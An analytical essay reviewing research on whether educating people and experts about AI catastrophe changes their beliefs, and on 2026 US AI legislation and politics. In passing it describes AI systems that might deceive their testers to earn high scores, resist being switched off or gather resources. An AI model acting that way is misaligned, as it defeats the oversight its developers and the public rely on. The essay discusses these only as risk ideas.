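
A trainee can spend a whole career in safety research and still speed up AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted scores. Safety researchers helped develop the method because nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system. OpenAI then used it to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, whose release set off the commercial race.

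Training a model on human feedback has some safety benefits, since it can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. But it also rewards answers that people like, whether or not they are correct, as in the feedback experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Human feedback is clearly useful commercially, but it is still unclear whether it would help control a much more capable system.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* made a more general version of this argument. Methods that make current systems behave well may not work on systems much smarter than people, and in the meantime they make it practical to use AI for more important tasks. If companies always go slightly beyond what their safety methods can handle, better methods will never produce a safety margin. The commenter had once believed an extreme version of this argument but no longer did.

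How much this matters depends on the research. Making models resistant to hostile inputs is unlikely to speed up capabilities because, as Woodside pointed out, it tends to reduce accuracy. Mathematical theory about how goal-seeking systems behave probably won't help companies sell chatbots in the near term either. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only about a dozen staff in total at the groups it classes under that kind of theory. Most other technical researchers work on or with existing AI models, so their discoveries are more likely to be useful to the companies that build those models.

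Outcome surveys can't detect any of this because they record people's jobs, not the effects of their work. An alumnus who spends five years making chatbots better at following instructions counts as a safety researcher even if the main result is a more popular product.

Some people in the field reply that fear of advancing AI capabilities has held back valuable safety work. Researchers keep results to themselves, so others can't build on them or find the mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has long kept some of its ideas private. Other people avoid working at frontier companies or choose unimportant doctoral topics to avoid speeding up AI progress. The companies still exist, but fewer of their employees worry about the risk. Legislators also have fewer respected AI researchers to ask about the danger. People tend to fear causing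 harm more than they value doing good, so researchers may give too much weight to a small chance of helping a company build stronger AI.

Safety researchers can sometimes avoid speeding up AGI by delaying discussion of their ideas. If anybody building AGI would have to discover an idea sooner or later, a safety researcher who has it early can wait for somebody else to publish it and then discuss it openly, and little is lost by the delay. Other cases are harder to judge. Safety evaluators who tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own may have given hobbyists the idea for AutoGPT, an early attempt at an autonomous agent. But other programmers were already building similar tools, so the tests probably sped up this work by a few weeks at most. The tests also began a kind of safety testing that governments and companies now use.

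Nobody has measured how much useful work has gone unpublished or undone for this reason, and measuring it would be hard. The case for general secrecy still looks weak. A small field has too few researchers to have them repeat each other's work, and most individual papers have little effect on how fast a frontier company moves. Trainees would do better to learn how to judge each result separately than to learn a rule of always or never publishing.

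### Whether fear keeps students out of AI

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has taught AI to a very large online audience, thinks talk of extinction is driving young people away from the field. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter to readers of The Batch, he asks whether society is scaring students out of careers that would be good for them and for everyone else. When he asked people who worried about extinction how it would happen, he found their answers frustratingly vague.

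Ng's evidence is thin. He cites high-school students on courses designed by a company called Kira Learning, who said they were uneasy about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction and didn't want to be part of that. He doesn't say how many students said so, how many others took the courses, or whether anyone dropped out. The students he mentions were taking the course, so unless it was compulsory, their fear had not kept them away. Ng accuses people who spread fear of having financial motives, but he has a financial interest himself, because his investment firm, AI Fund, has Kira Learning in its portfolio.

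He could still be right, but then it matters which students leave. Most will be the ones who took the warning seriously, because a teenager who doesn't believe in the risk, or doesn't care about it, won't give up a well-paid career to avoid it. Some of those who leave would have become builders, and their absence would slow development very slightly. By the earlier arithmetic, a frontier workforce 5% smaller would delay each new level of AI by about five days. The companies' remaining staff would also be less worried about the risk, on average. Others would have become safety researchers, and losing even 30 recruits would matter in a field of 600 people.

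Students who are frightened of AI may act differently if they learn that safety work exists. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes Adam Kaufman, who knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety team and made most of his close friends there. He later did MATS and now works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. He thinks he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do without the student team. He is one hand-picked example, but he had the same fear as the students in Ng's letter, and it led him into safety research.

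Field-building can also put people off AI safety. One MATS alumnus left feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved. 80,000 Hours thinks that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that those who never join are hard to survey. It worries most about putting off the most capable people, who have high standards and many other offers.

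## What people come to believe when they learn about AI

Some researchers think people fear an AI catastrophe because they know too little about AI, and others think people dismiss it because they know too little. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, call a lack of education about AI's abilities and limits one of the greatest causes of existential fear. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that AI experts who doubt the danger may simply not have read the arguments for it. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.)

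Both could be right, because they mean different things by knowledge. Hilliard and colleagues mean knowing what today's systems can and can't do. Field means knowing ideas from safety research, such as why a machine might resist being switched off. Someone can have either kind of knowledge without the other. An engineer, for example, can know exactly how a chatbot works without having come across those ideas. On the whole, people who hear the arguments for catastrophe become slightly more worried, at least for a few minutes afterwards. People who know more about how AI works tend to be less afraid of it, but also less keen to use it.

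Hilliard and colleagues didn't test their argument, which also depends on how dangerous AI really is. They cite forecasts that put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38% (skilled general forecasters) and 3% (AI experts). Judged by those forecasts, a widespread fear of robots taking over looks like a misunderstanding, but someone who put the chance at 30% would call the same fear well informed.

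### An evening at Harvard

The audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% at the public event at Harvard, but most respondents did not change their estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, covers the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. Of these, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

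The median rose further because attendees chose from seven ranges, and the middle answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. With ranges this wide, an increase from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise, while an increase from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

Much depended on how familiar people already were with the arguments. The following table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

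| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Two of the ten self-described experts moved down, by about one range each, and none moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments Kestin raised on stage. One was that chatbots learn from human writing and so may have a head start in understanding human values. Only two people moved, so the result could easily be due to chance.

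The timing of the familiarity question could also explain the pattern, because participants answered it only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they had known little before, and those who hadn't might have decided that they already knew the material.

Before the event, people who had read a lot about the risk gave much the same estimates as near-newcomers. This counts against the idea that studying the arguments makes people worry, but the audience was far from typical. A near-newcomer who spends an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably uneasy already. Even beforehand, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

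The results leave out about half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and those people may have been less impressed. Those who answered had just heard a speaker explain the danger and may have felt they ought to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people at a talk on another subject. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, was also the speaker, so he was helping to measure his own persuasiveness.

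After about an hour of talk and discussion, attendees were also more confident in their answers. Confidence rose most among those who had known only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had genuinely revised their beliefs. But the survey didn't test whether anyone understood the arguments, and a good speaker may have raised attendees' confidence as much as understanding the problem did.

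### Short texts and headlines

Much shorter lessons seem to change even more minds, if researchers just ask people whether they have changed their minds. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people in the United States one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. They spent an average of three minutes reading the text and answering the questions. Afterwards 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 59% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

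Wilson also reports 52% for a single text, which only about 25 people read. That text compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no good way to tell an honest candidate from a schemer. A story about gradually losing control of AI did better, at 68%, and an explanation of why AI systems might gather resources and avoid being switched off did worse, at 40%. With so few readers for each text, these differences could also be due to chance.

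Wilson calls the effect on concern moderate, but his statistic only compares the four texts with one another. He couldn't measure how much reading any of them changed people's concern, because he didn't ask about it beforehand or give some people a text about something else. His question also offered three ways to answer "more concerned" and only one to answer "less". Twenty of the 100 participants were friends and relatives, whom he thanks for listening to months of talk about AI risk.

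*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal poll that had a better design and found a much smaller effect. The group asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, showed each person one argument, and asked again. In the main poll, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

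The two studies differ most clearly on expert opinion. Of the people who read Wilson's text about worried experts, 80% said they had become at least slightly more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, expert opinion was the worst of all the arguments at raising estimates. One reader suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction, when the median participant had started at 11%. Someone who trusts experts might then lower her estimate, even if she now takes the danger more seriously.

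AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it did poorly at raising their estimates. This casts doubt on how much of the small average rise came from people following the reasoning.

The effect reversed when AI Impacts listed objections under each argument. Of the 40 people polled, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. At Harvard, where Soares could answer Kestin's objections on the spot, estimates rose. A small, casual poll can't settle the matter, but a course that presents both sides may leave students more or less worried depending on which side speaks last.

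*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three far larger, preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants were still much more concerned about the immediate harms. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, quotes this result to support the claim in its title. Teaching students about extinction probably won't make them stop caring about biased hiring software.

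Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think campaigners should talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead of extinction. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that these subjects raise concern about AI. They think warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives.

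This may be good advice for raising concern about AI in general, but people can have that concern without worrying about catastrophe. A mother who worries about what a chatbot is doing to her son may want an age limit on chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent a loss of control. A survey can distinguish these worries only by asking about each one separately. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes separate questions on loss of human control, lost jobs, safety testing and responsibility for harm.

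Telling people that the change is close may not alarm them either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which researchers Menon and Zhang told some people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 and told others 2030 or 2060. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Losing a job is a much more familiar danger than losing control of AI, so people may already have had firmer views on it.

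### Whether the change lasts

Public worry can lower the risk only if it lasts beyond the day of the talk. Kestin and Soares, Wilson, and AI Impacts all measured opinions straight after the lesson and did not survey participants again weeks later. Wilson had hoped to run larger studies but moved on to holding public workshops about AI risk.

Without a later survey, we can't tell whether the effect faded within days or lasted long enough to change how somebody votes. Attendees who raised their estimates at Harvard may have returned to their old views once they were back among families and colleagues who had not heard the talk, or they may have bought the book and grown more worried.

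A city library that wanted to offer a course on AI risk could test fairly cheaply whether it had a lasting effect on people's beliefs. It could randomly assign half of those who signed up to take the course in January and the other half to take it in July, then survey everyone in June. Any difference between the groups would have lasted for months, and little of it would come from politeness towards a speaker people had just heard.

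### AI experts who don't know the arguments

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the subject. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from safety research. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

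The paper's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is wrong, because the 21% are those who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Most of the experts probably couldn't have explained the idea, but fewer than four in five had never heard of it. The share who had at most heard of a concept was 33% for the alignment problem itself and 41% for Markov random fields, a specialised tool in machine learning.

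Experts who knew the safety ideas were more worried. One of these ideas was scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with the machine learning ideas, however.

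But these links were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. And 51% of the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well, so many had evidently reached the idea without knowing the term well.

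Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching sceptical experts about that research would make them worry. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if the worry came first. A researcher who is already alarmed by AI will read about safety and pick up its vocabulary, while a sceptic may stop after one article.

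The company people keep could also explain both their knowledge of the terms and their worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Such a programme presumably attracts people who already take the danger seriously, and then teaches them the terms. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, but if they knew every term and nearly all were worried, they could account for much of a weak correlation among 111 people. Nine in ten of the people emailed also never replied, and experts with no interest in safety had little reason to.

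A reading experiment in the same survey tests the effect of teaching more directly. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short texts: the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's well-known warning about several new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the experts reacted similarly to all four texts.

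Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could have missed a modest effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, which makes the survey a poor test of Yampolskiy's claim that the best literature convinces almost any intelligent reader. Still, the result makes it less likely that a short article will persuade large numbers of experts.

Some of the experts' comments also suggest that they understood the argument but disagreed with it. One objected that the reading extrapolated from a set of data points as if any trend must continue. A course could address that objection, but teaching the definition of instrumental convergence wouldn't.

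### Knowing how AI works

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested what people knew about AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about where AI is used, how it works and what rules apply to it. They then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. Students who knew less said they would use it more, by about half a point for every ten fewer correct answers.

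People who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it, but most people expect the opposite. In four surveys by Tully and colleagues, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives of a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all of them chose the more knowledgeable ones. Tully and colleagues think that people who don't understand AI are more likely to find it magical. A chatbot's love poem will seem more astonishing to someone who thinks that writing one requires feelings than to someone who knows how a program can produce one from patterns in text. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

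In another of the studies, with 1,000 participants, people who knew less about AI were more afraid of its impact on humanity, so knowledge doesn't necessarily make people cautious. The more knowledgeable people thought AI more capable and feared it less, but were still less interested in using it. The link between knowledge and fear was very weak, with test scores accounting for little more than 1% of the variation in fear.

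Tully and colleagues didn't teach anyone, so their study doesn't show what a course would do. If courses had the same effect, though, user literacy would slightly reduce demand for AI and therefore the revenue that pays for larger systems. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund teacher training, so they presumably don't expect it to reduce demand.

Two studies of students also link AI literacy with less fear. In *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, which covers 1,482 people, the correlation between literacy and anxiety was −0.434, much stronger than any that Tully and colleagues found for fear. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, found that those with higher literacy were less anxious about AI, which in turn was linked to fewer negative attitudes towards it. The paper warns that this doesn't prove that teaching AI literacy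 would reduce anxiety. Anxious students may avoid the subject. Nurses who worry less about being replaced by a machine also haven't necessarily formed any view on human extinction.

AI researchers also give fairly low estimates of the risk. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate of existential risk was 5%, a tenth of the Harvard audience's median before the event. Technical knowledge may have reassured them, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that. The Harvard respondents answered more than two years later and were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Both groups also selected themselves, and few people who expect AI to kill everyone will choose a career improving it.

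### What each study counts as knowledge

These results need not conflict, because the studies measured different kinds of knowledge about AI. A person could score high on one measure and low on another. Tully and colleagues gave people a quiz, mostly about how AI works and where it is used. Field asked experts to rate their familiarity with particular terms, and respondents to the Harvard survey reported how much they had heard or read about one set of arguments.

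Each kind of knowledge also gives people a different reason to feel safe or unsafe. Suppose one class learns that a chatbot produces text by predicting likely words and has no feelings. Some pupils will find it less frightening because it is less mysterious. Another class learns that a system trained to earn high scores may learn to deceive the people who test it. Those pupils now know a specific way AI could go wrong, and some will worry more. Both lessons are accurate, and a pupil could easily learn one without the other. The European framework for schools includes something close to the first lesson but nothing like the second.

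The specialised terms people use also reflect who they spend time with. Engineers use Markov random fields whatever their views on AI risk, but hardly anyone outside the safety community talks about instrumental convergence. Field may therefore have partly measured how much time people spend with others who worry about AI.

Li and colleagues cite research on ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. The first result seems to contradict the findings on fear, perhaps because knowing about a product includes knowing its faults. A lawyer who has read about court cases that ChatGPT invented, for example, knows about a fault that a test on the basics of AI might not cover.

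*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) uses both direct questions about named risks and scenarios that don't point out the risks in advance, because the two methods can produce different judgments. A student may call bias a serious problem on a questionnaire but fail to notice it in a story about a job application.

### Belief without much worry

Even people who think AI could end in catastrophe often don't worry about it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which 67% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Of those surveyed, 22% thought it at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, yet 72% worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. Asked which of five threats was most likely to cause extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose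 AI.

Most of the public already believed in 2023 that AI would become very powerful, which is the half of the lesson that Karnofsky's friend remembered. A course that mainly repeats this would tell them little new. Teachers would do better to spend the time on how control might fail, and Hilliard and colleagues would probably want them to cover what current systems can't do alongside it.

People supported drastic measures even though their daily worry about AI was low. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of US adults in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Opinions in the survey varied with how often people used AI, but also with age and gender. Frequent users may well be younger, so simply comparing users with non-users can't show how using AI affects opinions.

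Many people will therefore agree with strict rules for AI before anyone has taught them about the risk. Teaching them might still make them care enough to act. But Wilson asked only whether people had become more supportive of regulation, and Kestin and Soares asked only whether the risk should be a global priority. None of them asked whether people meant to write to a politician, join a campaign or change their vote.

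## Whether a better-informed public brings stronger regulation

Public worry about AI can lower the risk of catastrophe only if it leads to limits that developers obey. People must want AI controlled strongly enough for politicians to notice among voters' other demands. Voters or campaigners must then apply pressure, a legislature or a company must accept a limit, and someone must enforce it. In the United States, where most of the recent evidence comes from, a large majority already wants AI controlled. But Americans care more about the cost of living, and those who pressed for federal AI laws in 2026 faced opposition from the president.

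### How much people care

The Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. About 8 in 10 say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can say this in a survey without being willing to do anything about it.

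Salience is how much people care about an issue compared with other issues. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, describe a poll from 8–12 October that gives a better idea of it. Registered voters said what should be a high priority for the next Congress:

| Task for Congress | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Lower the cost of living | about 8 in 10 |
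| End the war with Iran | about 7 in 10 |
| Reduce the budget deficit | about half |
| Find common ground between the parties | about half |
| Pass new laws regulating AI | about 4 in 10 |
| Investigate the Trump administration | about 4 in 10 |
| End military aid to Israel | about 3 in 10 |
| Support President Trump's agenda | about 2 in 10 |

Four in ten is not negligible. Voters gave similar priority to investigating the administration, which the Democratic leader in the House had already named as a top priority. But perhaps half of the people who want AI under human control don't think new laws are urgent, though this comparison is rough because one figure covers all adults and the other only registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) shows a similar ranking. Half of adults were very concerned about AI's role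 in the economy, compared with 74% for petrol and energy prices and 73% for food and consumer goods.

Much of the concern isn't about catastrophe, either. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh in Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears. The other AI fears it mentions are about the environment, jobs and personal relationships, not loss of control. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, the 2026 survey was the first to include questions specifically about AI, so it can't show a rise, although Marketplace presents the result as AI climbing the ranking.

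The same survey gives a small reason to doubt that teaching people to use AI leads them to demand regulation. Gazzetta reports that 46% of people who used AI at least once a week feared it would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. Using AI may have reassured the weekly users, or people who were less worried to begin with may use it more.

A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Someone like him, who already thinks AI could be dangerous, might benefit from learning which bills are before Congress and who votes on them.

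### From worry to votes

Data centres are the one part of AI that Americans have found a way to vote against. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, May 2026) reported that seven in ten respondents opposed having one built locally, and that 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

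The law firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. That may overstate the result, because the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue, and that voters doubted them because of their perceived effects on the environment and local resources. Yet most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters were also the ones who opposed data centres. General unease about AI probably helped these campaigns, even if it didn't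 start them.

A data centre is also easy to campaign against because it has a known location and the council or the voters can refuse it on a particular date. The decision to train a more dangerous model happens inside a company, and most people never hear of it. In their survey of chatbot failures, Li and colleagues similarly found that participants noticed what appeared on the screen but missed what developers had decided beforehand.

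Congress has responded most readily to a visible problem with AI, its effect on electricity costs. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The frontier safety bills that Crowell & Moring describe were still proposals. Public concern about electricity costs is therefore likely to bring action sooner than concern about losing control of AI.

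### Where the bills stop

Legislators have written many bills that address catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, assess safety continuously and submit to independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban the release of superintelligence and to pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Another bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems.

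None of this was close to becoming law before the elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported a lack of consensus and Trump's continuing opposition to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window for action before the vote as "essentially shut". The Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out that any bill must still survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

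Lawmakers can also block each other. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Public concern doesn't help much in a dispute like this because few voters will hear about it.

Trump's opposition extends to state bills too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, wrote a bill covering developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and let employees sue if they were punished for exposing problems. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*,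 2026). Four months later Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a primary against a sitting senator, though the result alone doesn't show whether his AI bill helped him. He says he withdrew the bill and will bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Other states have legislated, including Illinois and California. California's history suggests that whether a bill becomes law depends as much on its content as on public support. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a less demanding bill that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed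 SB 53.

A federal law could weaken the rules that already exist. One section of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which were the core of Fiefia's bill. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a similar three-year freeze in another draft. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. A voter who tells her representative to "pass an AI law" could get one that blocks stricter state laws or one that allows them.

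### Enforcement

Companies can also accept limits without a law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that promises internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may do some good, since a company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment, but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Even a binding rule may achieve little if officials don't enforce it. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chip maker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist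 only in November 2026, after a spying scandal had made the company notorious. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend dangerous models, so a public that had pressed for the law would have to keep watching how the secretary used that power.

### What moved politicians in 2026

Public opinion alone can't explain why Congress became so interested in AI in 2026. In 2023, 63% of US adults in the survey by Anthis and colleagues already supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, but Congress didn't pass one.

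Incidents and insiders may both push lawmakers to regulate. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes lawmakers of both parties proposing rules as they grew more concerned, after recent cyber incidents, that developers were losing control of frontier models. It also cites a Semafor report that three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. That account comes from unnamed people close to the talks, who may have preferred a dramatic explanation. But if it is even partly right, one well-informed employee had a more immediate effect on those senators than years of polls.

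More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and some company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. These people already knew a great deal about AI, so their influence is evidence that informed people can affect regulation, but not that teaching the general public would.

Companies also lobby for particular wording. Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft that defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked the idea of a clear threshold. Few members of the public could judge whether 50 is the right number, so companies and a small group of specialists will have most of the influence over details like this.

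The restriction that seemed most likely to pass before the new Congress met had little to do with safety education. Lau and colleagues describe a push, strengthened by the scandal at Nvidia and backed by House leaders of both parties, to add tighter chip export controls to the annual defence bill. The leaders were responding to China and an alleged intelligence operation, and would probably have done so even if the public had known nothing about AI misalignment.

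Public understanding may still have mattered indirectly. A researcher's resignation makes news only if editors think readers will see why it is alarming, and senators can safely act on it only if voters will take it seriously. Most Americans thought in 2023 that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people, so the warning built on something many already believed. On this view, education prepares the public for an incident that may come years later, and a survey taken after a lecture would miss most of the benefit. This is plausible but hard to test, because every part of the country heard about the same incidents at about the same time.

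### Objections to raising the alarm

Some people who worry about AI have feared since 2023 that the public warnings came too early. If AI capable of causing extinction is still decades away, the politicians who repeated the warnings will look foolish in a few years, and they may refuse to listen again just as the danger becomes real. The usual reply is that AI will keep startling people, so nobody will think the subject was a fad, but if the startling advances are useful and seem harmless, people who enjoy them may conclude that the pessimists were wrong. The warnings don't seem to have been discredited so far, since a clear majority wants slower development, but that is only three years of evidence about a problem that might take twenty to appear. Speakers can easily protect themselves by admitting that they don't know when dangerous AI will arrive.

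Another objection is that people who misunderstand the danger will demand the wrong rules. Most of the data-centre measures were probably written to deal with water, noise and electricity, which have nothing to do with whether a model deceives its testers. A company could comply with all of these measures and still release a dangerous system. Legislators who want to look active may also require paperwork that takes up safety staff's time without preventing any harm.

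The data-centre campaigns might still reduce the risk unintentionally, by slowing AI development. Computing power limits AI research more than the number of researchers does, and the calculation used earlier for research labour implies that a company with 10% less compute would reach each new level of ability about three weeks later. But developers can build elsewhere, perhaps in a country with weaker rules, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it to work on safety. Better teaching could do more by showing people who already dislike data centres what else to ask for, such as a pause in AI development. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned both for a pause and against local data centres.

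Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, want to use the worries the public already has instead of correcting them. They argue that rapid job losses could bring labour unions into a worldwide campaign to ban advanced AI research. Unions have far more members than AI safety groups, and mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault than an AI accident is. A ban meant to protect jobs would also protect people from catastrophe. The strategy works only if jobs disappear quickly, because workers who lose them one by one may blame themselves and not organise. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore consider whether the safety community should oppose measures that soften the effects of job losses, and even support faster automation.

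They admit that trying to speed up layoffs is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring an authoritarian government to power and make international agreement harder. It also looks self-defeating, because a union official who discovered that some of her allies had been doing this would probably stop trusting all of them. The less drastic part of the proposal is more useful. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction can support some of the same limits, as long as both understand what the limits do.

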